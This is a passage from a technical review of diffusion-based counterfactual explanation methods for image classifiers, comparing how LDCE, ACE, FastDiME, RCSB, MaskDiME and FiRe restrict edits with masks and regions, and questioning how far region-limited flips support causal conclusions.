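LDCE, the method in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, filters the classifier's influence without restoring any pixels. It works on the compressed image of a latent diffusion model and compares two directions at every position i. One is the classifier's gradient g_i. The other, e_i, is the difference between the diffusion model's noise predictions with and without the target class as a condition, which indicates how the diffusion model itself would move towards that class. The gate is

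g_i stays if angle(g_i, e_i) ≤ γ, and becomes 0 otherwise

The threshold γ determines how closely the two models have to agree. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the gate improved FID from 21.70 to 14.03 but lowered the flip rate from 98.4 to 83.1 per cent. The L1 distance hardly changed, at 12,337 without the gate and 12,375 with it. The diffusion model still noises and redraws the positions where the gate removes guidance, so the original pixels aren't restored. The lost flips may have been adversarial or may have depended on a shortcut that the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class.

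### When restoring pixels undoes the flip

Weng and colleagues measured the effect of ACE's unguided blending when another method supplies the first edit. They edited the 4,000 CelebA images with FastDiME without a mask, then applied ACE's mask and its 5-step version of RePaint. The flip rate fell from 99.8 to 64.0 per cent for smiling and from 99.7 to 54.0 per cent for age. Face similarity also fell, by 0.02 on both tasks.

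Edits confined to a mask of this kind can still flip the classifier's decision. FastDiME-2 also takes its mask from an unmasked first edit, and with the same 15-pixel dilation it flipped 99.8 per cent of the images on both tasks. Its second pass is guided, so it can compensate for losing edits outside the mask that had contributed to the flip. ACE's blending stage is unguided and also redraws the content inside the mask, which can erase fine changes that the flip depended on. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of restoring pixels from that of redrawing the edit.

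ACE's own ablation comes closer to separating them. Its edits have already passed through the coarse filter during the attack, and adding the mask, which restores original pixels, lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points for smiling and 0.4 for age. Weng and colleagues report lower flip rates for the finished counterfactuals, however, which leaves some doubt that the mask's effect is this small.

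How much the mask reduces the edit's effect on the classifier depends on how much of the classifier's response lies outside it. A simple calculation, not taken from the papers, shows that this share can be large. Suppose that an edit changes a 20-by-20 square by 0.5 and every other pixel of a 128-by-128 image by 0.05. All the changes favour the target class, and the classifier's score weights every pixel equally. With ACE's settings, the threshold corresponds to a change of 0.075, and dilation enlarges the mask to 34 by 34 pixels. Restoring the pixels outside the mask removes 76 per cent of the gain in the score.

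Basing the mask on the classifier's gradients is one way to find pixels that matter despite changing little. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation*, a 2026 CVPR workshop paper, does this in two stages. The first stage optimises a change to an autoencoder's compressed version of the image for up to 25 steps and adds up the gradients, then smooths and thresholds them to form a soft mask. The second stage optimises the edit inside the mask until the prediction flips or it reaches 500 steps. As in FastDiME-2, the classifier still guides the edit after the mask is in place.

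The workshop paper tested several masks on 100 images of zebras and sorrel horses. Integrated gradients is an established saliency method.

| Where the edit happens | Mask | S³ | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | None | 0.74 | 0.51 | 99% |
| Pixels | Integrated gradients | 0.97 | 0.07 | 95% |
| Compressed image | None | 0.74 | 0.56 | 100% |
| Compressed image | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.53 | 100% |
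| Compressed image | Accumulated gradients | 0.95 | 0.81 | 99% |

The method's own mask, in the last row, brought the edits much closer to the originals, with one fewer flip in 100. A mask based on a single optimisation step did almost as well, with a flip rate of 98 per cent, so the first edit doesn't have to be complete. Masked pixel edits had the highest S³, but *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* describes them as full of artefacts and without semantic meaning. The method's realism varied by dataset. Its sFID was far worse than ACE's on CelebA smiles (17.8 against 4.0) but slightly better on CelebA-HQ smiles (19.4 against 20.2).

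A difference mask can also keep changes that have nothing to do with the classifier. If the first edit gives someone a new hairstyle, the hair passes the threshold, and the next stage can leave it altered. This is probably a bigger problem for FastDiME than for ACE, because at FastDiME's greater noise depth, much of the difference from the original may be redrawn detail, as DiME's unguided control suggested. ACE and FastDiME both compare the edit with the original image. Comparing it with an unguided run from the same noise instead would keep some of the redrawn detail out of the mask.

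## RCSB: a region fixed in advance

ACE and FastDiME derive their masks from what an edit changed, so an accidental change can end up inside the mask. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025) choose the region before the edit begins. Their method is called Region-Constrained Counterfactual Schrödinger Bridges (RCSB).

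Let the mask R be 1 where the image may change and 0 elsewhere. RCSB tries to draw an image x′ from

p( x′ | f(x′) = y′ and (1−R) ⊙ x′ = (1−R) ⊙ x )

An RCSB counterfactual is a realistic image that the classifier f assigns to the target class y′ and that equals the original x outside the region R. Preserving the surroundings is therefore a requirement, whereas older methods used a penalty that was weighed against the classifier's confidence. RCSB has no distance term inside R, so only the noise depth and guidance strength limit the edit there.

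The paper opens with a photograph of a jay, to be edited so that the classifier labels it "bulbul". An unrestricted method changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. RCSB made two counterfactuals, one changing only the head and the other only the body, and each flipped the prediction.

The idea of limiting a counterfactual to a region predates RCSB. *Making Heads or Tails*, from 2022, replaces regions of one photograph with regions from others, and each replacement must show the same part of the object as the region it replaces. RCSB instead generates new content to fit the rest of the picture.

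### From a damaged image to a complete one

In RePaint, noise hides the area around the hole while the model generates the new content. RCSB avoids this by using a different generator, the Image-to-Image Schrödinger Bridge (I²SB), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023.

A Schrödinger bridge is a random process that has to start from one given distribution and end at another. Wu and Li (2026), in *Causal Schrödinger Bridges*, state the standard problem as

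minimise KL(P ‖ Q) over P, subject to P_0 = μ_0 and P_1 = μ_1

Here Q is a reference process, such as the random motion of a diffusing particle, and P is the process to be found. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P departs from Q over whole paths. The two conditions fix the distributions at times 0 and 1. The distribution at time 1 has to be pure noise in an ordinary diffusion model, but a bridge can use any distribution there, including one of photographs with a region missing.

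Finding P is hard in general because it involves two coupled equations. I²SB simplifies the problem by learning from pairs, each consisting of a complete photograph x_0 and a copy x_1 whose hole contains noise. For a known pair, the state at time t is

x_t ~ N( x_0 + t(x_1 − x_0), αt(1−t) I )

RCSB sets α = 0, which places every state on the straight line between the two images, x_0 and x_1. Outside the hole, the two images are identical, so the pixels there stay the same along the line. Inside the hole, the state is (1−t)x_0 + t·z, where z is the noise.

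The classifier and the generator therefore both work with intact surroundings at every step. FastDiME also restores the surroundings before applying the classifier, but its denoiser still receives a noised copy of them.

### The algorithm

RCSB takes 100 steps from the partly noised image to the counterfactual:

1. Fill R with Gaussian noise and keep the other pixels, x_1 = (1−R) ⊙ x + R ⊙ z.
2. Start at an intermediate point on the line, x + τ(x_1 − x).
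3. Let the bridge network predict the complete image x̂_0 from the current state x_n. Compute the gradient of log f(y′ | x̂_0) with respect to x_n.
4. Smooth this gradient with ADAM, an optimisation rule common in the training of neural networks.
5. Divide the smoothed gradient by the length of the first one, multiply it by the guidance scale s, and add it to x_n. Call the result x̄_n.
6. Move towards the predicted image, x_{n−1} = (1−ρ_n) x̂_0 + ρ_n x̄_n, and return to step 3.

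The weight ρ_n is σ²_{n−1}/σ²_n, where σ²_n is the variance that the reference process has accumulated by step n.

Sobieski and colleagues added these components one at a time and measured FID on about 2,000 images of zebras and sorrel horses, with a region covering 30 per cent of each image. Applying the classifier directly to the partly noised images gave an FID of 46.4. Using the clean-image estimate in step 3 lowered it to 27.5, the largest improvement. Smoothing lowered it to 23.1, normalisation to 20.2 and starting at an intermediate point to 16.1. They did not report flip rates for this comparison, so it shows only that the images became more realistic. The last improvement is also partly automatic, because starting at an intermediate point keeps more of the original image.

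ADAM keeps two running averages for every pixel value, m for the gradient and v for its square, and returns roughly m/√v. At the first step, m is the gradient and v is its square, so the result is +1 or −1 for every pixel value, up to a constant that cancels in step 5. The first push has length s and changes every pixel value by the same amount, as in the fast gradient sign method. If the gradient at a pixel later keeps changing sign, positive and negative values cancel in m but not in v, and the pushes at that pixel shrink. This dampens the erratic gradients that Sobieski and colleagues suspected of causing artefacts.

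The weight ρ_n reduces the classifier's influence towards the end. If the variance grows evenly, ρ_n is 0.99 at the first of 100 steps, 0.5 at the second-to-last and 0 at the last. Because the last weight is 0, the classifier's push can reach the finished image only through the network's later predictions, which should remove patterns that don't belong in a photograph. But the gradient passes through the network, so guidance also favours changes that survive this filtering, as in ACE's attack. The weighting differs from the one Bayes' rule implies, but Sobieski and colleagues preferred it because it gave more meaningful pictures.

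The starting point τ is the noise depth, which the paper calls trajectory truncation. At τ = 0.6, the formula for x_t mixes the original and the noise in the proportions 0.4 to 0.6. A diffusion model has the same proportions at ᾱ ≈ 0.31, so the region starts out slightly noisier than DiME's images (ᾱ ≈ 0.40) and far noisier than ACE's (ᾱ ≈ 0.90). At τ = 0.4, the equivalent ᾱ is 0.69.

In the printed algorithm, the gradient in step 5 acts on the whole image, and no later step restores the original pixels outside R. This doesn't match the stated problem, because preserving those pixels exactly requires such a step. The published code presumably includes one.

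### Choosing the region automatically

By default, RCSB takes the region from Integrated Gradients. This saliency method gives each pixel a share of the classifier's score by following the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph. The pixels with the highest values tend to be scattered. In an example with a squirrel, the top 5 per cent were dots with no clear connection to any part of the animal.

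RCSB therefore divides the image into square cells of c by c pixels, adds up the absolute values in each cell, and keeps the highest-scoring cells until they cover a fraction a of the image. With 16-pixel cells, the same 5 per cent covered only the squirrel's head. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 such cells, so a region of 10 per cent contains about 26 of them.

The choice of saliency method moderately affects the results. Sobieski and colleagues tried eleven methods on zebras and sorrel horses, keeping all other settings the same. Flip rates ranged from 86.0 per cent for Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the prediction changes, to 98.4 per cent for the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients reached 97.4 per cent with a better FID than the plain gradient (9.5 against 15.2).

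### Results on ImageNet

The main experiment uses RCSB to explain a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on three pairs of similar ImageNet classes: zebra and sorrel, cheetah and cougar, and Egyptian cat and Persian cat. For each pair, RCSB edited the training images that the classifier had labelled correctly, about 2,000 in all, to turn each into the other class. The scores for ACE and LDCE come from Farid and colleagues. Sobieski and colleagues ran DVCE themselves because they couldn't fully reproduce its original evaluation.

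The table gives results for zebras and sorrels, the hardest pair, with RCSB at three settings. All three use 4-pixel cells and τ = 0.6. Setting A lets 10 per cent of the image change, B 20 per cent and C 30 per cent.

| Method | Flip rate | S³ | COUT | sFID | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCSB, A | 94.7% | 0.88 | 0.74 | 16.2 | 8.0 |
| RCSB, B | 97.4% | 0.86 | 0.72 | 17.4 | 9.5 |
| RCSB, C | 99.7% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 20.4 | 13.0 |
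| DVCE | 57.8% | 0.62 | −0.21 | 43.9 | 33.1 |
| LDCE, class labels | 88.0% | 0.78 | −0.06 | 107.2 | 84.2 |
| LDCE, text prompts | 81.0% | 0.71 | −0.21 | 107.2 | 82.4 |
| ACE, ℓ1 | 47.0% | 0.92 | −0.45 | 122.7 | 84.5 |
| ACE, ℓ2 | 81.0% | 0.90 | −0.25 | 98.4 | 67.7 |

RCSB flipped more predictions than any earlier method in the table, and its images were far more realistic. Only ACE's images were closer to the originals, as measured by S³, and the closest version of ACE flipped fewer than half of the predictions. On the other two class pairs, all three RCSB settings flipped at least 99.9 per cent of predictions, and setting A had the highest S³ of any method (0.92 for cheetahs and cougars, 0.87 for cats).

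The realism scores somewhat overstate the quality of RCSB's edits. At least 70 per cent of each counterfactual is untouched pixels from a real photograph, so the whole image can score well even if the new content is poor. Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge this for FID, and sFID has the same weakness. COUT doesn't have this bias, and RCSB has a clear advantage on it. Every earlier method had a negative COUT score on zebras and sorrels, which means its most heavily changed pixels contributed little to flipping the prediction.

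The comparison with DiME and FastDiME is less useful because the methods seem to have failed to transfer from faces to ImageNet, so the results are probably not a fair measure of either. When adapted to ImageNet, DiME flipped no predictions and FastDiME flipped between 14 and 20 per cent. On zebras and sorrels, their S³ was only about 0.2, so the edited images had little in common with the originals.

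Settings B and C differ only in area, but A also uses a guidance scale of 3 instead of 1.5, so comparing it with either doesn't isolate the effect of area. Between B and C, increasing the area from 20 to 30 per cent raised the flip rate by 2.3 percentage points and lowered S³ by 0.04. A second experiment on zebras and sorrels, with 16-pixel cells, allows a comparison of smaller regions at equal guidance.

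| Area | Guidance scale | τ | FID | S³ | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 10.1 | 0.92 | 95.8% |
| 10% | 3 | 0.4 | 10.8 | 0.90 | 94.3% |
| 15% | 2 | 0.4 | 11.2 | 0.89 | 97.7% |
| 15% | 3 | 0.4 | 13.5 | 0.87 | 99.5% |
| 15% | 3 | 0.6 | 14.2 | 0.85 | 98.6% |
| 15% | 4 | 0.4 | 15.3 | 0.86 | 99.6% |

At a scale of 3 and τ = 0.4, enlarging the region from 10 to 15 per cent raised the flip rate by 5.2 points and lowered S³ by 0.03. Stronger guidance had a similar effect until nearly all predictions had flipped, after which it only moved the images farther from the originals.

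In RCSB, less noise kept the image closer to the original and, unlike in DiME and TIME, also flipped slightly more predictions. This is probably because RCSB always divides the remaining path into 100 steps, so starting with less noise doesn't reduce the number of steps guided by the classifier. In DiME, each step removed from the noise depth also removes a guided step. The best combination in the table, with a τ of 0.2, matches the S³ of ACE's closest version and flips twice as many predictions.

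Some of these flips could be closer to adversarial examples, because a shallow start gives the network less noise to remove and less freedom to redraw the region. The paper does not test whether a second classifier agrees with the new labels, and its results for other classifiers give some reason for doubt. With setting A on zebras and sorrels, RCSB flipped 98 to 100 per cent of images for five of eight other classifiers. For a robust ResNet50, it flipped only 36.2 per cent, although the edits were larger (S³ of 0.65).

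Sobieski and colleagues suggest that tuning the settings for this network would easily improve the result. They may be right, but small regions might also be enough for ordinary classifiers partly because those classifiers respond to patterns that a robust one ignores. Repeating the test with tuned settings and checking the edits with independent classifiers would help distinguish between the two explanations.

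RCSB can change more than colour and texture. With setting A, it flipped 97.2 per cent of pretzels to bagels, 97.8 per cent of hatchets to hammers and 98.9 per cent of paperknives to wooden spoons. DVCE flipped 77.4, 92.8 and 88.2 per cent respectively.

RCSB needs 100 forward passes through the bridge network and 100 backward passes for the gradients to make each counterfactual. ACE needs 520 forward and 500 backward passes on ImageNet, and LDCE needs 191 of each. The paper calls RCSB the most efficient approach, but its comparison leaves out FastDiME, which uses about 60 passes on faces and doesn't backpropagate through the diffusion network.

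### What the bridge contributes

To separate the effect of the bridge from that of the guidance, Sobieski and colleagues combined their smoothed and normalised gradients with RePaint, MCG and DDRM, three inpainting methods built on ordinary diffusion models. MCG corrects each denoising step with a gradient that reduces the mismatch with the known pixels. DDRM treats the missing region as a linear measurement problem and uses the solution to combine known and generated content. All three used automatically chosen regions.

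| Generator | FID | S³ | COUT | Flip rate | Network passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePaint | 63.8 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 99.3% | 2,410 |
| MCG | 43.2 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 96.0% | 1,000 |
| DDRM | 42.5 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 99.6% | 200 |
| Bridge, setting C | 13.0 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 99.7% | 100 |

The flip rates for zebras and sorrels are almost as high without the bridge, so most of RCSB's success in changing the prediction comes from the guidance and the region. The bridge mainly improves realism and closeness. RePaint's S³ of 0.55 shows that a picture can become quite different even when all the changes are inside a mask.

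Part of the gap may come from differences in sample size and starting noise level. The budget of 24 GPU hours per task allowed only about 400 images for RePaint and 800 for MCG, and FID tends to be higher for small samples. DDRM processed about 2,000 images, as many as RCSB, but its FID was still more than three times RCSB's. The paper also doesn't mention truncation for the adapted methods. If they started from pure noise inside the region, they had nothing of the original object to preserve, and some of RCSB's closeness comes from starting at an intermediate noise level.

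### Regions chosen without the classifier

A region for RCSB can come from any source. To select whole objects, Sobieski and colleagues used LangSAM, a program that outlines the object named in a text prompt. They discarded masks that covered more than 40 per cent of the image, because the bridge was trained on holes covering 20 to 30 per cent and performs worse above 40 to 45. They also assigned irregular shapes from the bridge's training data to images at random, to imitate arbitrary choices by users.

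In another test, they avoided the pixels that matter most to the classifier. They set the highest attribution values to zero before adding up the values in each cell, then chose the highest-scoring cells, covering 10 per cent of the image. A selected cell can still include a few important pixels, but most of its score comes from less important ones. The table gives the flip rates for all these regions next to those for setting A.

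| Region | Zebra, sorrel | Cheetah, cougar | Egyptian, Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attributions, 10% of the image (setting A) | 94.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Whole object, up to 40% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Random shapes, 10–20% | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Random shapes, 20–30% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Top half of attributions excluded, 10% | 78.5% | 93.1% | 94.6% |
| Top 70 per cent of attributions excluded, 10% | 79.2% | 95.7% | 94.2% |

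RCSB can flip most predictions with almost any region. Even when the selection ignored the top 70 per cent of attribution values, RCSB flipped about 80 per cent of predictions for the hardest pair and about 95 per cent for the others. S³ dropped little, staying between 0.86 and 0.92. The guidance scale was 3 for the regions chosen by attribution and 1.5 for the others, so the rows aren't fully comparable, but the flip rate is high in all of them.

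Sobieski and colleagues present these results as evidence of RCSB's versatility. In the examples with random shapes, RCSB mostly edited where the shape overlapped the animal and left grass and sky alone. This versatility also makes the counterfactuals harder to interpret.

### What a flip inside the region shows

The paper claims that a region constraint permits causal conclusions. In the example of the jay, one can "state with certainty" that the new prediction rests on the changed head or the changed feathers, depending on the region. Part of this claim is correct. Write the original image as (x_R, x_C), where x_R is the content of the region and x_C is everything else. The classifier is a fixed function, and the experiment evaluates it twice:

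f(x_R, x_C) = y and f(x′_R, x_C) = y′

Only the first argument differs, so the change inside R caused the flip. Causal inference is usually harder because, as Wu and Li note, nobody observes the counterfactual world, but one can run a classifier on both images. A smaller region rules out more possible causes. With an unrestricted edit, R is the whole image, so the same conclusion tells the viewer very little.

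The conclusion holds only given the unchanged part x_C. Sobieski and colleagues give the example of a bird whose new red eye changes the label only because of other features already in the image. On a different bird, the same eye might have no effect. They add in their limitations section that the method doesn't reveal how the classifier's response depends on interactions between objects.

The flip also doesn't show that the original prediction rested on R. In one of the paper's examples, a user marked either the paws or the snout of a cat, and giving either part a tiger's colouring changed the prediction from "cat" to "tiger". An arctic fox became a red fox through changes to its ears and muzzle alone, or to its paws and stomach alone. If a flip showed that the original prediction rested on the changed region, each of these predictions would have rested on two separate regions, and the experiments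 with random and low-attribution regions would add many more.

A hypothetical example, not from the paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose the classifier favours "cat" over "tiger" by a score of 2.0, with 1.8 coming from the snout and 0.2 from the paws. An edit that paints bold stripes on the paws changes their contribution from 0.2 to −3.0, so the total falls to −1.2 and the label changes to "tiger". The paws supplied only a tenth of the original score, but the edit worked because stripes are strong evidence for a tiger wherever they appear.

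Finding out what the original prediction relied on requires removing evidence, whereas guidance adds evidence for the target class. One could fill the same region several times without guidance and measure how far the score for the original class falls. In the example, a neutral fill would lower the score by 1.8 at the snout and by 0.2 at the paws. The same control would show how often replacing the region's content flips the prediction without classifier guidance. Sobieski and colleagues don't report such a test.

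High flip rates for arbitrary regions also weaken the claim that the constraint protects against confirmation bias. A user who suspects that a classifier recognises foxes by their ears will mark the ears, and RCSB will probably produce a flip there. The user may take this as confirmation, although marking the paws would probably have produced a flip too. To test the suspicion, the user has to compare the ears with other regions of similar size, for example by how small an edit is enough to flip the prediction in each.

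Several features can change together inside R. If R covers a bird's head, an edit may alter the beak, eye, crest and plumage together. The mask then narrows the cause to the head but not to one of these features. Smaller regions would help separate them, but each needs its own run, and a feature such as overall colour is not confined to one region.

Two small user studies suggest that people find the restricted edits easier to interpret. In the first, 13 of 15 participants with a background in machine learning considered RCSB's counterfactuals more useful than DVCE's for understanding the classifier, though the examples came from the paper's own illustrations. Fourteen of the 15 preferred marking regions themselves to receiving a finished explanation. In the second study, 11 other participants looked at five misclassified images. On average, about 80 per cent said that they could identify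 the features whose absence had caused the mistake. Their descriptions usually matched what RCSB had added, which shows that participants could recognise the edits, but the study couldn't confirm that the missing features had caused the mistakes because nobody knew the true cause.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) argues that existing methods focus too narrowly on image quality or minimal change and neglect fidelity, understandability and sufficiency. This criticism applies to RCSB's main evaluation, whose five measures cover realism, similarity, sparsity and flips. The user studies address understandability, but no experiment tests whether RCSB can find a known cause planted in the classifier.

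Sobieski and colleagues made more cautious claims in the conference version than in the preprint (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024). In the preprint, they concluded that RCSB lets its users "infer causally" about the model's reasoning. They also said that one example, in which lemons became more orange and the label changed to "orange", should increase trust in the classifier. In the conference version, they keep a heading about causal inference but describe the lemon edit only as consistent with human intuition, and they replace the conclusion with a discussion of limitations. In an appendix, they warn that visually appealing regions may make users overconfident.

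### Regions that match an object

Sobieski and colleagues make their strongest case for causal conclusions with regions that contain exactly one object. If the task is to recognise an animal's species, they argue, the region should cover only the animal. In a picture of lemons and other fruit, an unrestricted edit of the lemons would also slightly change the other fruit, and any of those changes might have influenced the label. If the edit is restricted to LangSAM's outline of the lemons, the change in label must be due to the lemons.

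Such regions can also clarify a puzzling prediction. One photograph showed a volcano and a seashore, and the classifier labelled it "volcano". RCSB edited only the seashore, and the label changed once the water was a lighter blue and shapes like stones had appeared. These changes give some idea of what the classifier associates with a seashore. The outline also protects other objects from the generator's errors. Diffusion models often draw hands badly, but an edit confined to a snake can't distort a hand in the same picture.

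An exact outline keeps the background from changing, which rules it out as the cause of a particular flip but also means the edit can't reveal whether the classifier relies on it. Suppose a classifier recognises zebras partly by dry grass. Changing the zebra into a sorrel may still flip the label, and the viewer sees a sensible edit to the animal with no sign that the classifier also uses the grass. The appendix acknowledges that a classifier may depend on shortcuts the edit never touched.

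The obvious remedy is to reverse the mask and edit only the background. If that changes the label from "zebra" to "sorrel", the classifier is responding to something other than the animal. The current bridge is poorly suited to this test because it can handle masks of only up to 40 to 45 per cent of the image, and a zebra that fills 30 per cent of a photograph leaves a background of 70 per cent. Editing smaller patches of background is possible, but it can miss a shortcut that depends on the whole scene.

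### The generator's training data

Sobieski and colleagues also argue that the generator should be trained on the same images as the classifier. Stable Diffusion, which TIME and one version of LDCE use, was trained on about 5 billion images, whereas an ImageNet classifier is trained on about 1 million. An edit by Stable Diffusion can therefore look realistic and flip the prediction while containing things that were absent from the classifier's training data. They doubt that such an edit is a proper counterfactual, since the classifier shouldn't be expected to handle unfamiliar content correctly. RCSB's bridge for ImageNet was trained only on ImageNet.

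Training the generator on the same data as the classifier makes sense if the aim is to find out what the classifier learned from that data. Someone who plans to use the classifier on new photographs may also want to know how it responds to unfamiliar content, which a broader generator could produce. A generator that shares the classifier's training data also learns the same coincidences and tends to reproduce them. Features that usually occur together in the data are therefore likely to change together inside R, which makes it harder to tell which of them caused the flip.

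In LDCE's results on zebras and sorrels, the version with Stable Diffusion flipped fewer predictions than the version with an ImageNet model (81 against 88 per cent), and its edits were less close to the originals (S³ of 0.71 against 0.78). These results don't settle the matter, because the two generators also differ in how they receive the target class, and neither score measures whether an edit contains content that was new to the classifier.

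The requirement adds to the work of using RCSB, because every new dataset needs its own bridge. For the lower-resolution CelebA faces, where RCSB also performed well, Sobieski and colleagues trained a bridge for 100,000 iterations, starting from DiME's diffusion model.

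## MaskDiME and FiRe: masks that follow the classifier

RCSB sets the region to edit before the edit begins, but the pixels that matter to the classifier can change during the edit. For example, once a mouth starts to open into a smile, the classifier may respond to teeth that weren't in the original image. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes a new mask at every denoising step, using the classifier's gradients on the current image. FiRe, by several of the same researchers, also updates its mask from gradients but makes the whole edit at a single noise level.

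### Two masks at every step

MaskDiME keeps DiME's diffusion model, noise depth (60 of 200 steps) and loss weights, so it needs no training. Like FastDiME, it replaces DiME's repeated denoising runs with the one-step clean-image estimate x̂. It also multiplies the guidance gradient by a scale s, which is 8 for CelebA.

The masks come from the size of the classifier's gradient at each pixel of the current clean image x_t:

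G_t = |∇ L_class(x_t)|, averaged over the colour channels

The noisy-level mask M^z contains the top k per cent of pixels in this map. The clean-level mask M^x contains only the top fraction ρ of those pixels. MaskDiME then dilates both masks with a 5-pixel square. Each round has three operations:

1. Take a guided denoising step, but keep its result only inside M^z. Outside, insert a copy of the original noised to the same level, as RePaint does.
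2. Estimate the clean image from z_{t−1}, and restore the original outside M^x: x_{t−1} = M^x ⊙ x̂(z_{t−1}) + (1−M^x) ⊙ x.
3. Apply the classifier to x_{t−1}. Its gradient supplies the next pair of masks and the next guidance step.

MaskDiME can start masking immediately because its first gradient comes from the original image, whereas FastDiME starts masking halfway through the run.

Guo and colleagues added the smaller mask because the classifier's gradient shrank towards the end of the run when they used one mask for both purposes. By then the clean image already resembled the target class, and the perceptual and L1 terms dominated the guidance. Hiding part of the edit from the classifier presumably keeps it less confident, so its gradient stays larger for longer.

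A pixel that drops out of M^z loses its edit, because the next step overwrites it with the noised original. At the last step, the inserted copy of the original contains no noise, so the finished counterfactual differs from the original only inside the last mask.

The percentage k is a poor guide to how much of the image may change. For smiles, k is 5 per cent, or 819 pixels of a 128-by-128 image. Dilation enlarges the mask to about 6.5 per cent of the image if these pixels form a compact square, but to about 72 per cent if they are scattered at random. MaskDiME therefore confines an edit more tightly when the classifier's gradients are more clustered.

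### What the mask and the guidance scale contribute

Guo and colleagues tested the components on the CelebA smile task.

| Variant | FID | MNAC | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1, no mask | 95.76 | 6.15 | −0.16 | 55.2% |
| s = 8, no mask | 15.94 | 5.71 | 0.96 | 100.0% |
| Fixed mask | 4.21 | 2.98 | 0.70 | 99.7% |
| s = 8, one adaptive mask (ρ = 1) | 0.71 | 2.66 | 0.81 | 100.0% |
| s = 8, two adaptive masks (ρ = 0.5) | 0.71 | 2.78 | 0.87 | 100.0% |

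Stronger guidance produced the flips, but without a mask, the edits at s = 8 changed nearly six attributes on average. A single adaptive mask more than halved that number without losing any flips, and gave much more realistic images than a fixed mask. The smaller second mask raised COUT but slightly increased the number of changed attributes, so it made the edit stronger but not more selective.

Guo and colleagues attribute the poor result at s = 1 to the one-step clean-image estimate. That can't be the whole explanation, because FastDiME uses the same estimate and loss weights, and it flipped 99.8 per cent of smiles without its mask in Weng and colleagues' ablation. Some other difference between the two implementations must matter, and the larger scale may partly compensate for it.

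The supplement to *MaskDiME* (2026) varies the mask size. Raising k from 5 to 10 per cent on CelebA improved COUT from 0.87 to 0.93 but worsened FID from 0.71 to 0.82. The trade-off was steeper on the higher-resolution CelebA-HQ, where COUT rose from 0.69 to 0.87 and FID from 2.51 to 4.54. As with RCSB, part of the lower FID is an automatic result of using a smaller mask.

It also reports the time and peak memory needed for 1,000 CelebA smile edits on one GPU.

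| Method | Minutes | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 584 | 1.0 GB |
| ACE, ℓ1 | 124 | 12.5 GB |
| RCSB | 90 | 11.1 GB |
| FastDiME | 46 | 1.0 GB |
| MaskDiME, s = 1 | 39 | 1.0 GB |
| MaskDiME, no mask | 22 | 1.0 GB |
| MaskDiME | 19 | 1.0 GB |

MaskDiME was about 30 times as fast as DiME and 2.4 times as fast as FastDiME. Most of its speed advantage over FastDiME comes from the guidance scale. With s = 1, MaskDiME took 39 minutes, probably because many images failed at the first classifier weight and needed a second or third pass. Computing the masks adds almost no time, since the guidance already requires the classifier's gradient.

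MaskDiME also worked on ImageNet, where DiME and FastDiME had largely failed. On zebras and sorrel horses, it flipped the classifier's decision for 99.7 per cent of images and reached an S³ of 0.94, compared with at most 0.88 for RCSB's main settings. However, its images were less realistic, with an FID of 32.5 against 8.0 for RCSB's best setting. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of generating images across many classes, but RCSB was tested on the same classes.

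Misplaced masks may be part of the reason. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that gradients on ImageNet are noisy and spatially inconsistent, which can put the mask in the wrong place. They set k to 10 per cent there. If the selected pixels were scattered at random, dilation would cover about 93 per cent of the image. RCSB avoids such scatter by ranking whole cells of pixels. Guo and colleagues suggest using a separate program to find the mask, which would take more computation.

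### Why FiRe stays at one noise level

MaskDiME updates its mask during the run, but the noise level changes too. Zeng and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to control where an edit goes. Early in the run, heavy noise lets the diffusion model make large changes, but these easily spread into irrelevant regions. Later, the noisy state is close to a clean image and changes are easier to confine, but the model can alter little of what the image shows.

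In the one-number example used for DiME, the variance of the possible clean values is about 0.6 where DiME starts and nearly zero at the end. Many faces fit the noisy state at the start, and each step affects the hair and background along with the mouth. By the end, only one face fits, so moderate guidance can hardly change it.

FiRe, short for fixed-noise refinement, adds a moderate amount of noise once and stays at that level. It makes up to 15 small changes to the same noisy state and predicts a clean image after each one. Its noising formula is

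z_t = (1−t) x + t ε

with t = 0.4. A diffusion model has the same ratio of image to noise at ᾱ ≈ 0.69, so FiRe works with less noise than DiME has at its starting point (ᾱ ≈ 0.40).

### Clean images in one step

This design needs a good clean image after every change. DiME's denoising runs are too slow to produce one each time, and the one-step estimate x̂ is blurry. FiRe instead uses Pixel Mean Flow (PMF), a generator from *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) that turns a noisy state into a sharp image with a single network call.

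Along the straight line from x to ε, the noisy state moves with velocity ε − x as t increases. Many pairs of image and noise can produce the same z_t, so a network trained to predict the velocity learns the average over these pairs, v(z_t, t). Following v back to t = 0 in many small steps gives a sharp image. Taking the whole distance in one step gives the blurry estimate again, because z_t − t·v(z_t, t) is the average of all clean images that fit z_t.

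PMF instead learns the average velocity along the curved path between two times r and t:

u(z_t, r, t) = (1/(t−r)) ∫ v(z_s, s) ds, integrated from s = r to t

With r = 0, the expression z_t − t·u(z_t, 0, t) gives the end of the path directly. To avoid computing the integral during training, multiply both sides by t−r and differentiate with respect to t:

v = u + (t−r) du/dt

The network outputs a clean image, which the training procedure converts into u. Training then adjusts the network so that the right-hand side matches ε − x as closely as possible.

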